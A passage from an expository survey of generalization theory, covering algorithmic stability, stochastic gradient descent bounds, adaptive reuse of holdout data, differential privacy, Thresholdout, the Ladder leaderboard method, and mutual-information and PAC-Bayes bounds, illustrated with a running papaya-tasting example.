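Replacing one training example changes the true risk by at most 2β and the training error by at most 2β + M/n, so it changes the gap by at most 4β + M/n. Because the n examples are independent and each has a limited effect on the gap, McDiarmid's inequality, a generalization of Hoeffding's, shows that the gap is close to its average with high probability. The replace-one identity shows that this average is at most 2β.

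If β is zero, the bound reduces to the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of 3.9 points for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence. If β is 1/n, the margin is about 20 points. It still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so Bousquet and Elisseeff call a learner "stable" only if its β falls as fast as 1/n. Differential privacy is a stronger form of the same requirement, since it limits how much one example can change the probability of any output, not only the loss.

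Many standard learners meet the condition because they *regularize*: they minimize the average training loss plus a penalty, λ times the squared size of the rule. For such a learner, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove

β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn)

where σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction and κ limits the size of the inputs. One example contributes only 1/n of the total loss, while the penalty makes the objective curve upward around its minimum. Removing the example can therefore shift the minimum only by an amount of order 1/(λn). The argument requires the loss to be *convex*, meaning bowl-shaped in the prediction, as it is in support vector machines and regularized least squares.

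A strong penalty makes the learner stable but worsens its fit to the data. For a support vector machine with κ = 1 and 1,000 examples, the bound's margin is 82 points at λ = 0.1, 12 at λ = 1 and 4 at λ = 100. But at λ = 100 the penalty keeps every output within 0.1 of zero. The loss in this bound reaches zero only when the output is at least 1 on the correct side, so the training loss cannot fall below 0.9, which is too high for the bound to be useful despite its small margin.

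Uniform stability also excludes many learners. For a loss that counts errors, the change in loss is always 0 or 1, so a deterministic learner has β = 1 unless it always returns the same model. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by scoring the machine's numerical output before it is converted to a yes or a no. Their method also doesn't suit learners that only minimize training error, because the training error of those learners is too optimistic an estimate of true risk. They write that a stable learner has to accept a significant number of training errors, though no more than the noise in the labels accounts for. The theory therefore doesn't cover learners that fit their samples exactly.

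The term 4nβ in the bound is also larger than necessary. A common choice is to shrink λ like 1/√n, so that the penalty fades as the sample grows, and β is then of order 1/√n as well. If β = 1/√n, the margin at 95% confidence never falls below about 4.9, however large the sample, which makes the bound useless for losses between 0 and 1. Feldman and Vondrák removed most of this excess in two papers of 2018 and 2019, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy tightened and simplified the result in 2020. Apart from constants, the margin became β·ln n·ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n). For β = 1/√n, this shrinks almost as fast as the margin of a holdout.

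### A learnable problem without uniform convergence

For yes-or-no prediction, a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for learning, so stability does not add to the set of learnable problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that in more general problems, stability can establish learnability where capacity measures like VC dimension cannot.

In their example, the task is to guess the centre of a cloud of points. Put in terms of papayas, each fruit has infinitely many measurements, and a separate coin toss decides whether the instrument records each one. A guess must lie within distance 1 of the origin, and its loss is its distance from the fruit, counting only the recorded measurements. Suppose every papaya measures zero on everything. The best guess is then zero throughout, with a true risk of zero.

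After n papayas, any given measurement has a 1 in 2^n chance of never having been recorded. Since there are infinitely many measurements, some will have been missed every time. A guess that puts 1 on one missed measurement and 0 on all others has zero training error. On a new papaya, the instrument records that measurement half the time, so the guess's true risk is one half. Such a guess exists at every sample size, so uniform convergence fails. Even with only about a million measurements, there is a 63% chance that at least one is never recorded across 20 papayas.

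The all-zero guess fits the sample equally well, so a learner that minimizes training error might still pick it by luck. The paper rules this out by adding a tiny term to the loss that is smaller for guesses near 1. The minimizer is then unique, and its true risk is at least one half, although a risk of 0.01 is attainable.

A penalty on the squared size of the guess solves the problem. The penalized learner has a stability of order 1/(λn), by much the same argument as Bousquet and Elisseeff's. If λ shrinks like 1/√n, the learner's excess risk goes to zero at the same rate, whatever the distribution and however many measurements there are. Uniform convergence fails among the guesses within any distance of the origin, however small, so the usual explanation of regularization, that it narrows the collection of rules until uniform convergence holds, doesn't apply here. No fixed limit on the size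 of the guess would work for all distributions either, because the limit has to shrink to zero if the papayas sit at the origin and stay at 1 if they sit at distance 1.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go on to a general theorem. They call a problem *learnable* if some learner's expected excess risk goes to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution. A problem is learnable if and only if there is a learner that is stable and whose training error approaches the lowest available as the sample grows. (Stability here means that replacing one example, averaged over which one it is, changes the loss on any given example by an amount that goes to zero.)

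A stable learner that nearly minimizes training error also nearly minimizes true risk on average, because stability makes the expected gap between training error and true risk small, and the lowest training error is on average no higher than the lowest true risk. For the converse, take any learner that succeeds on every distribution and run it on only √n of the n examples, say 100 out of 10,000. The new learner is stable because changing one of the 10,000 examples usually changes nothing. Its training error stays near its true risk because the 9,900 unused examples act as a holdout. To show that it also nearly minimizes training error, the proof treats the sample itself as a distribution. The original learner must succeed on that distribution too, and the true risk there is the training error.

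Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, had argued that stability is necessary and sufficient for learners that minimize training error to succeed. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, that line of argument showed the necessity of stability only in settings where uniform convergence is also necessary.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable learner exists, and the one in the proof throws away 99% of its data. Other successful learners can be unstable, as a counterexample from the same paper shows. In it, a model is a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss is 1 if the next number drawn is on the list. One learner returns its own sample as the list, unless the sample contains a repeat, in which case it returns an empty list. If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, every training example is on the list, so the training error is 100%,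 but a new number never is, so the true risk is zero. The learner also succeeds for every other distribution, even though it is about as unstable as a learner can be.

### Stochastic gradient descent

These results mostly concern learners that find an exact minimum, but modern models come from procedures that stop short of one. The most common is *stochastic gradient descent*, which at each step picks a random training example and moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the uniform stability of this procedure, averaged over its random choices.

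Their proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on two samples differing in one example. At each step, the runs pick a shared example with probability 1 − 1/n and the differing one with probability 1/n. A step on the differing example can add at most 2L times the step size to the distance between the two sets of parameters, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the parameters move. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, steps on shared examples never increase that distance. Adding up the steps gives the first row of this table, in which T is the number of steps, t is the number of the current step, and s limits how fast the slope of the loss changes.

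| Loss | Step sizes | Limit on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | at most 2/s | 2L² × (sum of step sizes) / n |
| Strongly convex (curving upward by at least γ everywhere) | constant, at most 1/s | 2L² / (γn), for any number of steps |
| Non-convex, between 0 and 1 | at most c/t, never increasing | of order T^(sc/(sc+1)) / n |

In the convex case, with L = 1 and a constant step of 0.01, ten passes over the data give a limit of 20 points, whether there are a thousand examples or a million. For the limit to fall as the sample grows, the steps have to shrink too. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) constructed convex losses and samples on which the instability grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes, so a better proof could improve only the constant. They add that in practice performance on new data does not commonly get worse as training goes on. The bound is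 therefore accurate for the worst case but describes ordinary cases poorly.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, where a small difference in parameters can lead to different slopes, so even a shared step can drive the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. If training goes through the data in random order, they reach it on average about halfway through the first pass, when the steps have already become small. With s, c and L all equal to 1, the limit on the gap is 28 points for ten passes over 1,000 examples and 2.8 points for ten passes over 100,000.

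These figures depend heavily on the step sizes. With c = 10 in place of 1, the limit for 100,000 examples is 4.1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. With c = 1, the steps are so short that a million of them add up to about 14, compared with 10,000 for a million steps of 0.01. Hardt and colleagues conclude that if the method reaches a low training error quickly, the resulting model generalizes. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that it is unclear whether training can reach a low error within the number of steps the theorem allows.

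Zhang and colleagues improved the non-convex bound for shrinking steps. For sc = 1 and a fixed number of passes, the bound falls from order 1/√n to order 1/n. They also studied constant steps, which are important in practice. For some smooth non-convex losses and pairs of samples, they proved that the distance between the two runs grows exponentially with the number of steps, so no proof can give a much better bound without further assumptions about the loss or the data.

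Experiments cannot establish uniform stability, because the definition covers every possible sample and every possible example. Retraining a network with one example replaced shows the effect only for that sample and that example. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a learner by assuming that it is stable. One could estimate the average in the replace-one identity by retraining many times, but that average is the expected gap, and a holdout already gives a good estimate of the finished model's gap after a single training run.

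More recent work therefore often uses weaker, averaged forms of stability. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that *momentum*, a common modification in which each step also carries over part of the previous ones, might speed up training but worsen generalization. Attia and Koren later found that one momentum method, run with full rather than random gradients, can become exponentially unstable in the worst case, even on convex losses. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, instead measure the average distance between the two models. For smooth convex losses and a constant momentum parameter m, they find that momentum worsens the known stability bounds by a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), which is about 32 for m = 0.9 and does not grow with the number of steps. With suitable step sizes, the excess risk still falls like 1/√n, the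 best rate possible in general. They also cite stability results for some neural networks, but their own theorem assumes a convex loss, and the loss in neural network training is not convex.

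## 2014 to 2016: what happens when validation data are reused

Bounds computed from training data are often too loose to use, so most people check their models on a holdout, and they usually check more than one model. Dwork and colleagues list common reasons for reusing a holdout: tuning a learner's settings, choosing which measurements to include, deciding when to stop training, and entering competitions that score every submission on one test set. In each case, the result of one check influences the next model.

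This adaptive reuse removes the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires. If the papaya buyer scores two models on 10,000 held-out papayas and builds a third from the better one, the third model depends on the holdout as well as on the training sample.

The union bound still applies if it covers every model she might have built. Suppose she makes 500 checks, each with only two possible results, "better" or "worse". She could then end up with any of 2^500 final models, one for each sequence of results. The margin at 95% confidence is 13 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 500 models fixed in advance. The term ln k in the formula becomes k·ln 2, so the margin grows like √k.

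### A majority vote of coin tosses

An attack on competition leaderboards shows that this growth is real. Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests, publishes a test set's inputs but withholds the labels, and it scores each submitted list of guesses against some of those labels. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder* how an entrant can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the problem.

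Suppose that taste on some island is a coin toss, so that every model is right about new papayas half the time. The host holds the labels of 10,000 papayas and tells entrants what share of them each submission got right. An entrant then does the following:

1. Submit 500 models, each of which gives every papaya a random label, and note the scores.
2. Flip every prediction of any model that scored below 50%, so that it now scores above 50%.
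3. For each papaya, predict the majority vote of the 500 models.

The score of a random model has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is half a point for n = 10,000. After the flips, every score is at or above 50%, and the average lead is 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 points. (On a bell curve, 0.8 standard deviations is the average distance from the centre.) Each vote therefore matches the hidden label with probability 50.4%. Among 500 votes on one papaya, the correct side leads an even split by 2 votes on average, and the standard deviation of the count is 11.2. The lead is 0.18 standard deviations, which makes the majority right on about 57% of the holdout. In general, with Φ standing for the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point:

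holdout accuracy of the vote ≈ Φ( 0.8·√(k/n) )

The vote's accuracy on new papayas is still 50%. The best of the 500 random models would score only about 51.5%, so most of the bias comes from combining the models rather than from choosing the best one. Ten thousand submissions would raise the vote's score to 79%. Blum and Hardt's version discards the models that scored below 50% instead of flipping their predictions, so it uses only half of the submissions and reaches about 55% with 500.

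They prove that, with probability at least two thirds, the lead is of order √(k/n) even if every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which would hinder the attack only if the test set had more than ten billion labels. In a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, that score kept improving with more submissions while the vote's accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near one half.

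### Differential privacy

The scores in this attack are stable in the sense of the older theory, since replacing one papaya in 10,000 changes a score by at most 0.01 points. Yet 500 such scores are enough to build a badly overfitted model. As Dwork and colleagues point out, the older notions of stability do not *compose*, which means that several stable steps, each chosen using the results of the last, can add up to an unstable procedure. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) also mentions that further processing of a stable output can destroy uniform stability.

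A condition invented to protect people whose records are in a database has neither defect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, were the first to use it against overfitting. A randomized procedure W is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every two samples x and x′ that differ in one example and for every set R of possible outputs:

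P( W(x) is in R ) ≤ e^ε · P( W(x′) is in R ) + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an output with a 20% probability on one sample has at most a 22.1% probability on the other. δ allows for rare exceptions and should be tiny. Reporting an exact score is not private, because if replacing one papaya changes the count of right answers from 5,012 to 5,013, the output "5,012" goes from certain to impossible.

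Adding noise to the average fixes this. *Laplace noise* of scale σ is a random number drawn from a symmetric distribution that peaks at zero, with an average distance from zero of σ. One example can move an average over n examples by at most 1/n, so adding this noise makes the average private with ε = 1/(σn) and δ = 0. For 10,000 papayas and σ of half a percentage point, ε is 0.02.

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a short proof that a private analysis cannot overfit on average. It concerns *statistical questions*. Such a question assigns each example a number between 0 and 1. Its sample answer is the average over the sample, and its true answer is the average over the distribution. For a model, the loss is a question of this kind, whose true answer is the true risk. Suppose a private procedure looks at a sample and outputs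 a question. By the replace-one identity, with the question's value in place of the loss, the average value on example i is the expected sample answer while i is in the sample, and the expected true answer once a spare has replaced it. Privacy keeps the two close:

1. For every level z, the replacement changes the probability that the chosen question gives example i a value above z by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ.
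2. Adding up these probabilities over all z from 0 to 1 gives the average value on example i, which therefore obeys the same limit.

The expected sample answer is therefore at most e^ε times the expected true answer, plus δ. The same argument works in the other direction, and no answer exceeds 1, so:

| expected true answer − expected sample answer | ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

An ε of 0.02 allows an expected gap of about 2 points.

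The proof covers a series of questions because of two properties of differential privacy. Anything computed from a private output without another look at the data is equally private, so the buyer can take majority votes of noisy scores, or do anything else with them, without weakening the guarantee. Private steps also compose. For k steps with the same ε, the total ε is at most kε, and a finer argument gives about ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) when ε is small, but adds a small δ′ to δ. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) calls this a modular way to design methods, since each step can be checked separately.

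For 500 noisy scores with ε = 0.02 each, the simple sum is 10. The finer rule, with δ′ set to one in a million, gives a total of about 2.6, which is still too large for a useful guarantee. With a holdout of a million papayas and the same half-point noise, that total falls to about 0.024. The expected gap is then at most about 2.4 points for any strategy for choosing questions, including the majority vote.

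These limits concern averages, in which errors can cancel. Bassily and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that large individual errors are also unlikely. Suppose a private method had a 1% chance of giving at least one badly wrong answer in a series. The method is run on 100 independent samples, and an observer who knows the true distribution picks the worst question from all the runs. The observer only processes private outputs, so the whole experiment is private, and a version of the proof above limits the average error of the question picked. But there is a 63% chance that at least one run would include a badly wrong answer, and the observer would find it, which contradicts the limit. Their theorem therefore holds with high probability and for all the questions at once. If the answers stay within α of the sample answers and the whole series is private with ε = α and a small enough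 δ, every answer is within a constant multiple of α of the truth.

Differential privacy is sufficient but not necessary for generalization when data are reused. In 2019, Shenfeld and Ligett proved that a weaker condition, *local statistical stability*, is both necessary and sufficient, but by 2022 it had not led to any new methods. Differential privacy also limits how much information an output carries about the sample, and later work used that amount of information as a measure of dependence.

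### What k questions cost

The noise determines how large a sample adaptive queries require. For a total ε of about α over k answers, each answer can have an ε of only about α/√k. The noise in each answer is then of order √k/(αn), which must be smaller than α, so n must be at least of order √k/α². Dwork, Feldman and colleagues gave a bound of order √k/α^2.5 in 2014, and Bassily and colleagues reduced it to √k/α².

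For k questions fixed in advance, (log k)/α² examples are enough to answer them all to within α. For adaptive questions with exact answers, Bassily and colleagues put the requirement at about k/α², because an analyst who has seen the exact answers to about α²n random questions can find another on which a sample of n examples is wrong by α. Collecting a new holdout for every question also takes about k/α² examples in total, so reusing one holdout with exact answers saves almost nothing in the worst case. If noise is added to the answers, the requirement grows with √k instead of k.

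Methods that answer every question need a sample that grows roughly as √k, where k is the number of questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer about n³ adaptive questions from n examples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this to order n², which matches what adding noise achieves. Both proofs assume that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and that the number of features per example grows with n, since a sample that covers nearly every possible example can answer any question accurately. If each example has about n² yes-or-no features, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

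Their proof borrows a method for catching film pirates. A company gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of watermarks. A *fingerprinting code* is a choice of patterns that lets the company trace a pirated copy to at least one of the customers who combined their copies to make it. If the company sends out a series of films, it can cut off each pirate it traces and continue until it has found them all. In the proof, the examples in the sample correspond to the pirates, and the answers correspond to the pirated copies. A hostile analyst asks questions that work like watermarks, uses the answers to identify which examples are in the sample, and then asks a question on which those examples are unrepresentative.

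This analyst knows the true distribution, unlike anyone who needs a holdout. The √k law is therefore a worst-case limit, and ordinary analysts may cause much less error. The error also depends on the number of *rounds*, where a round is a batch of questions fixed before any of them is answered. Blum and Hardt cite a method from the 2014 paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues that has error of order √(r·log k/n) for r rounds. The majority-vote attack has only two rounds, the 500 random models and then the vote, so using a separate half of the holdout for each round defeats it. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) observes that an analyst who knows the number of rounds can compute a limit on the error before starting.

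Other methods can answer exponentially many questions in n, far more than n². They keep an estimate of the whole distribution and correct it only when a question exposes an error. Bassily and colleagues' version needs about √(log |X|)·log k/α³ examples to answer k questions to within α, where |X| is the number of possible examples. Its running time grows with |X|, so nobody can run it on data with 100 yes-or-no features, where |X| is 2^100.

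It took longer to settle how the number of examples needed depends on the accuracy α. The lower bounds left open the possibility that √k/α + 1/α² examples were enough, which is far fewer than √k/α² when α is small. According to Lyu and Talwar's *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024), a 2018 paper had shown that √k/α² is necessary for any method whose answers are close to the sample averages as well as to the truth, so a method that needed fewer examples would have to give some answers that are not close to the sample averages.

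Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) found such a method in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* and verified their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The method splits the data into a short stack of blocks and answers each question with a weighted average over the bottom block, plus noise. For every question, noisy tests compare each block's answer with that of the block above. If the two answers differ by more than a threshold, the method shifts the weights of both blocks to bring the answers closer together. The top block's weights always stay equal. The proof shows that corrections become about four times rarer with each step up the stack, so the upper blocks reveal little about their examples and remain reliable. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples the method needs matches the lower bound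 of √k/α + 1/α², so about 1/α² adaptive questions need no more data than a single question does.

| How the data answer k questions | Examples needed for error α, without constants and logarithms of 1/α | Growth from 100 to 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages, questions fixed in advance | log k / α² | 2 times |
| Exact averages, adaptive questions | k / α² | 100 times |
| Noisy averages, adaptive questions (Bassily and colleagues) | √k / α² | 10 times |
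| Stack of reweighted blocks, adaptive questions (Gribelyuk and colleagues) | √k/α + 1/α² | 4 times for α = 5 points |

None of this changes the limit on how many questions can be answered at a fixed accuracy. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) still puts that limit at about n² without further assumptions.

### A reusable holdout

An analyst who already has a training sample does not need the holdout to answer every question. It only has to catch the cases in which the training sample is misleading. Dwork and colleagues built their 2015 method, Thresholdout, on this idea. It takes a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and works as follows:

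1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training sample and the average on the holdout. Add new noise of scale 4σ to the working threshold for this comparison only.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, draw a new working threshold, and reduce B by one.
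5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

When the two averages agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Only step 4 uses up the privacy budget, however many of these answers she receives. She can look at the training sample as much as she likes. The number of questions can be exponential in n, provided that the number on which she overfits the training sample grows more slowly than n².

The constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a holdout of about 17 million examples. Using a new holdout for every question would take 530,000 examples in total, and Thresholdout needs fewer than this approach only beyond about 30,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues therefore used a lower threshold in their experiment than the proof calls for, and they say the proof's values are not meant for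 direct use.

The experiment imitates a common way of building a classifier. Each example has 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label set by a fair coin toss, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on average. The training sample and the holdout each have 10,000 examples. The analyst computes each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets. She keeps the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least one standard deviation from zero, then takes the k of these with the strongest training correlations. Her classifier adds up the chosen attributes, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation, and predicts the sign of the total.

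With k = 500, this classifier scored over 63% on both the training sample and the ordinary holdout, averaged over 100 repetitions, while its true accuracy was 50%. About one attribute in 20 passes the filter by luck, and the correlations of those that pass average 1.5 standard deviations from zero instead of 0.8. Using 1.5 in place of 0.8 in the majority-vote formula gives 63%. The analyst did use held-out data, but she used it both to choose the attributes and to score the classifier.

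Dwork and colleagues then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, with T = 0.04 and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise. The classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate, though it could be off by up to 4 points when the training and holdout averages differed by no more than that. An attribute's correlations on two such samples typically differ by about 0.014, well below the threshold, so Thresholdout usually returned the training value, which revealed almost nothing about the holdout.

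A method could also prevent overfitting by hiding real patterns. To test for this, a second experiment shifted 20 of the attributes slightly in the direction of the label, so the best possible rule would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier and did not overfit.

### The Ladder

Counting possible records also shows why the margin is smaller when few checks fail. Suppose 1,000 checks each return "pass" or "fail". There are 2^1000 possible records of the results, but at most 10^30 if no more than 10 checks fail. With 10,000 examples, a union bound over the records gives a margin of 19 points if any number of checks can fail and 6.3 points if at most 10 can. Dwork and colleagues use this argument for a method that returns only "pass" or "fail" and needs no noise.

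Blum and Hardt applied the same counting to leaderboards, where the host only has to know how good the best submission so far is. Their method, the *Ladder*, keeps a current best error rate and a step size η. It computes each submission's holdout error. If that error is lower than the current best by more than η, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of η and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise it publishes the old best again, so the entrant learns only that the submission did not beat it by more than η.

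An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most about 1/η times. A list of the submissions that set a new best, with each new best score, records the whole history of a competition. For k submissions, this list takes about (1/η)·log(k/η) bits, compared with at least one bit per submission if every score reveals something new. Combining Hoeffding's inequality for each model with a union bound over all possible histories shows that, for a suitable η, the published best is within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true risk among the submissions.

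For 500 submissions and 10,000 labels, the proof gives a margin of about 16 points at best, which is wider than the 7 points that the majority vote gains when scores are exact. For 500,000 submissions, the margin is only 19 points, while exact scores would let the vote reach nearly 100%. Blum and Hardt also prove that every method's error is at least of order √(log k/n), even for submissions fixed in advance, and leave the gap between the two rates as an open problem.

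The Ladder is consistent with the n² limit because it does not estimate the risk of every submission. An entrant with many accounts can recover some of the information the Ladder withholds. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, with M accounts, the Ladder needs on the order of M/α³ examples to keep the error within α.

Blum and Hardt's experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. With 4,000 labels, the bias stayed within the range expected for the best of k random submissions when attacked by a majority vote adapted to exploit the Ladder. Random guesses produce only about log k updates, because each new best is harder to beat by luck.

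They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes of place in the top ten were not statistically significant. Because the teams had barely overfitted, this shows that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary contest, but not that it helps. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is sometimes harmless because analysts use the holdout only to see whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, which is in effect running the Ladder.

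## 2016 to 2020: bounding the gap by the information a model holds about its sample

The buyer's 500 checks, each answered "better" or "worse", can reveal at most 500 bits about her holdout. They may reveal far less, such as when nearly every answer would be "worse" whichever papayas she had held out. *Mutual information* measures how much they actually reveal. Russo and Zou used it in 2016 to limit the bias that adaptive analysis causes. In 2017 Xu and Raginsky extended the result to learners in general, with the training sample in place of the holdout.

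### Mutual information

The *entropy* of a random quantity W measures how hard its value is to predict. If W takes the value w with probability P(w), its entropy H(W) is the average of ln(1/P(w)), in units called *nats*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or one *bit*. A choice among M possibilities has an entropy of at most ln M, reached when all are equally likely.

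Let S be the training sample and W the model that the learner returns. Both are random, because chance decides which papayas end up in the basket and the learner may use random numbers. The mutual information between them is:

I(S;W) = H(W) − H(W|S)

Here H(W|S) is the average entropy of the model once the sample is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(S;W) is also the amount by which seeing the model reduces uncertainty about the sample. If the learner uses no random numbers, the sample determines the model, so H(W|S) is zero and I(S;W) equals H(W). The mutual information is zero for the learner that always answers "no". The lookup table stores its whole sample, so its mutual information is as large as the sample allows.

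An equivalent definition of mutual information compares two ways of pairing samples with models. In a *true pair*, the learner trained the model on that sample. In an *independent pair*, the sample and the model come from separate runs. Mutual information is the average, over true pairs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the pair is under training than under independent pairing.

### The bound and its proof

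For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is:

| expected gap | ≤ √( I(S;W) / (2n) )

Russo and Zou proved a version for finite collections of rules, which used the information between the model and the list of all the rules' training errors. Xu and Raginsky removed the restriction to finite collections. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, give a short proof of a more general statement. For the bound above, it runs as follows:

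1. Score a model by its average loss on a sample. Over true pairs, this score averages to the expected training error. In an independent pair the sample is fresh for the model, so the score averages to the expected true risk. The expected gap is the difference between these two averages.
2. For any function g of a sample and a model, the average of g over true pairs is at most I(S;W) + ln( average of e^g over independent pairs ). This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.
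3. Let g be λ times the difference between the model's true risk and its average loss on the sample, for some λ > 0. In an independent pair, that average loss is a mean of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, centred on the true risk. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality then limits the logarithm in step 2 to λ²/(8n).
4. Together these steps give λ × (expected gap) ≤ I(S;W) + λ²/(8n). Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(8n·I(S;W)) produces the bound. Repeating the argument with −λ limits a gap in the other direction.

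Hoeffding's inequality applies here as it does in the holdout guarantee, because an independent pair consists of a finished model and fresh data. The mutual information accounts for replacing that pair with the model and the sample it was trained on.

Suppose the papaya buyer's learner picks one of a million rules after seeing 1,000 papayas. However it picks, the model's entropy is at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so the average gap between training error and true risk is at most √(13.8/2,000), or 8.3 points. The union bound for the same problem was 9.4 points, but it holds with 95% confidence, while the information bound limits only the average gap. For the 1,000 coin-tossing rules and 20 papayas, the information bound is 42 points. The winning rule gets about 17 of the 20 right on average, so its expected gap is about 35 points.

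The bound improves when the learner usually returns the same rule. If it returns one favourite rule on 90% of samples and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest of the million, the entropy falls to 1.7 nats and the bound to 2.9 points. The union bound and the VC dimension are the same for both learners, since both choose from the same list. Mutual information also depends on the distribution. If samples from a distribution always favour the same rule, the output of even a learner with a million options reveals little about its sample.

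### Noise and privacy

A learner can also lower its mutual information by adding randomness, which raises H(W|S). Xu and Raginsky look for the learner that minimizes the training error plus 1/β times the mutual information, where β sets the balance. They then replace the mutual information with an upper bound that does not involve the unknown distribution, and the learner that minimizes the new sum is the *Gibbs algorithm*. It returns each rule with a probability proportional to a weight fixed in advance times e^(−β × training error), so a lower training error makes a rule more likely but never certain.

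This algorithm is differentially private because replacing one of the n examples changes any rule's training error by at most 1/n, and therefore its probability by at most a factor of e^(2β/n). Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) recall in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that any learner that is differentially private with parameter ε and δ = 0 has mutual information of at most ε²n/2. The average gap is therefore at most ε/2, about half of what the replace-one argument gave, and for the Gibbs algorithm ε/2 is β/n.

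With 1,000 papayas and β = 100, the gap is at most 10 points on average, even if the collection of rules is infinite. With a million equally weighted rules, the noise can raise the algorithm's average training error above the lowest available by up to ln(1,000,000)/β, or 14 points. Increasing β to 500 lowers this bound to 2.8 points but raises the limit on the gap to 50 points.

Low mutual information does not make a learner private, however. In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily and colleagues consider rules that label exactly one reading tasty. A learner that picks at random among the rules consistent with its sample reveals at most 2 bits about that sample. Any learner that is private with δ = 0 and returns such a rule needs a sample whose size grows with the number of possible readings. They also cite a 2012 result by De that the weaker form of privacy, with δ above zero,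 need not limit mutual information.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

McAllester had proved closely related bounds in the late 1990s. They go by the name *PAC-Bayes*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The buyer fixes a distribution over rules before she sees any data, called the *prior*. After seeing the sample she chooses another distribution, the *posterior*, and makes each prediction with a rule drawn at random from it. The *KL divergence* from prior to posterior is the average, over rules drawn from the posterior, of the logarithm of posterior probability divided by prior probability. In the form that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every posterior at once:

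average true risk ≤ average training error + √( (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

With a million rules of equal prior probability, 1,000 papayas and 95% confidence, a posterior that puts all its weight on one rule has a KL of ln(1,000,000) and a margin of 10.9 points. If it spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 rules that all fit well, KL falls to ln(1,000) and the margin to 9.2 points. Langford's unequal shares of δ work in the same way, with each rule's share acting as its prior probability. PAC-Bayes also gives a smaller margin when the posterior spreads its weight over several rules that fit well.

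Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022) explain how PAC-Bayes bounds relate to mutual information in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*. If the prior is the distribution of models that the learner would return over all possible samples, the KL divergence averaged over samples is exactly I(S;W). Any other prior gives a larger average, but nobody can use this one directly because it depends on the unknown data distribution. With a cruder prior, someone who has only one sample can compute a PAC-Bayes bound that holds with high confidence for that sample.

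### Infinite information and a small gap

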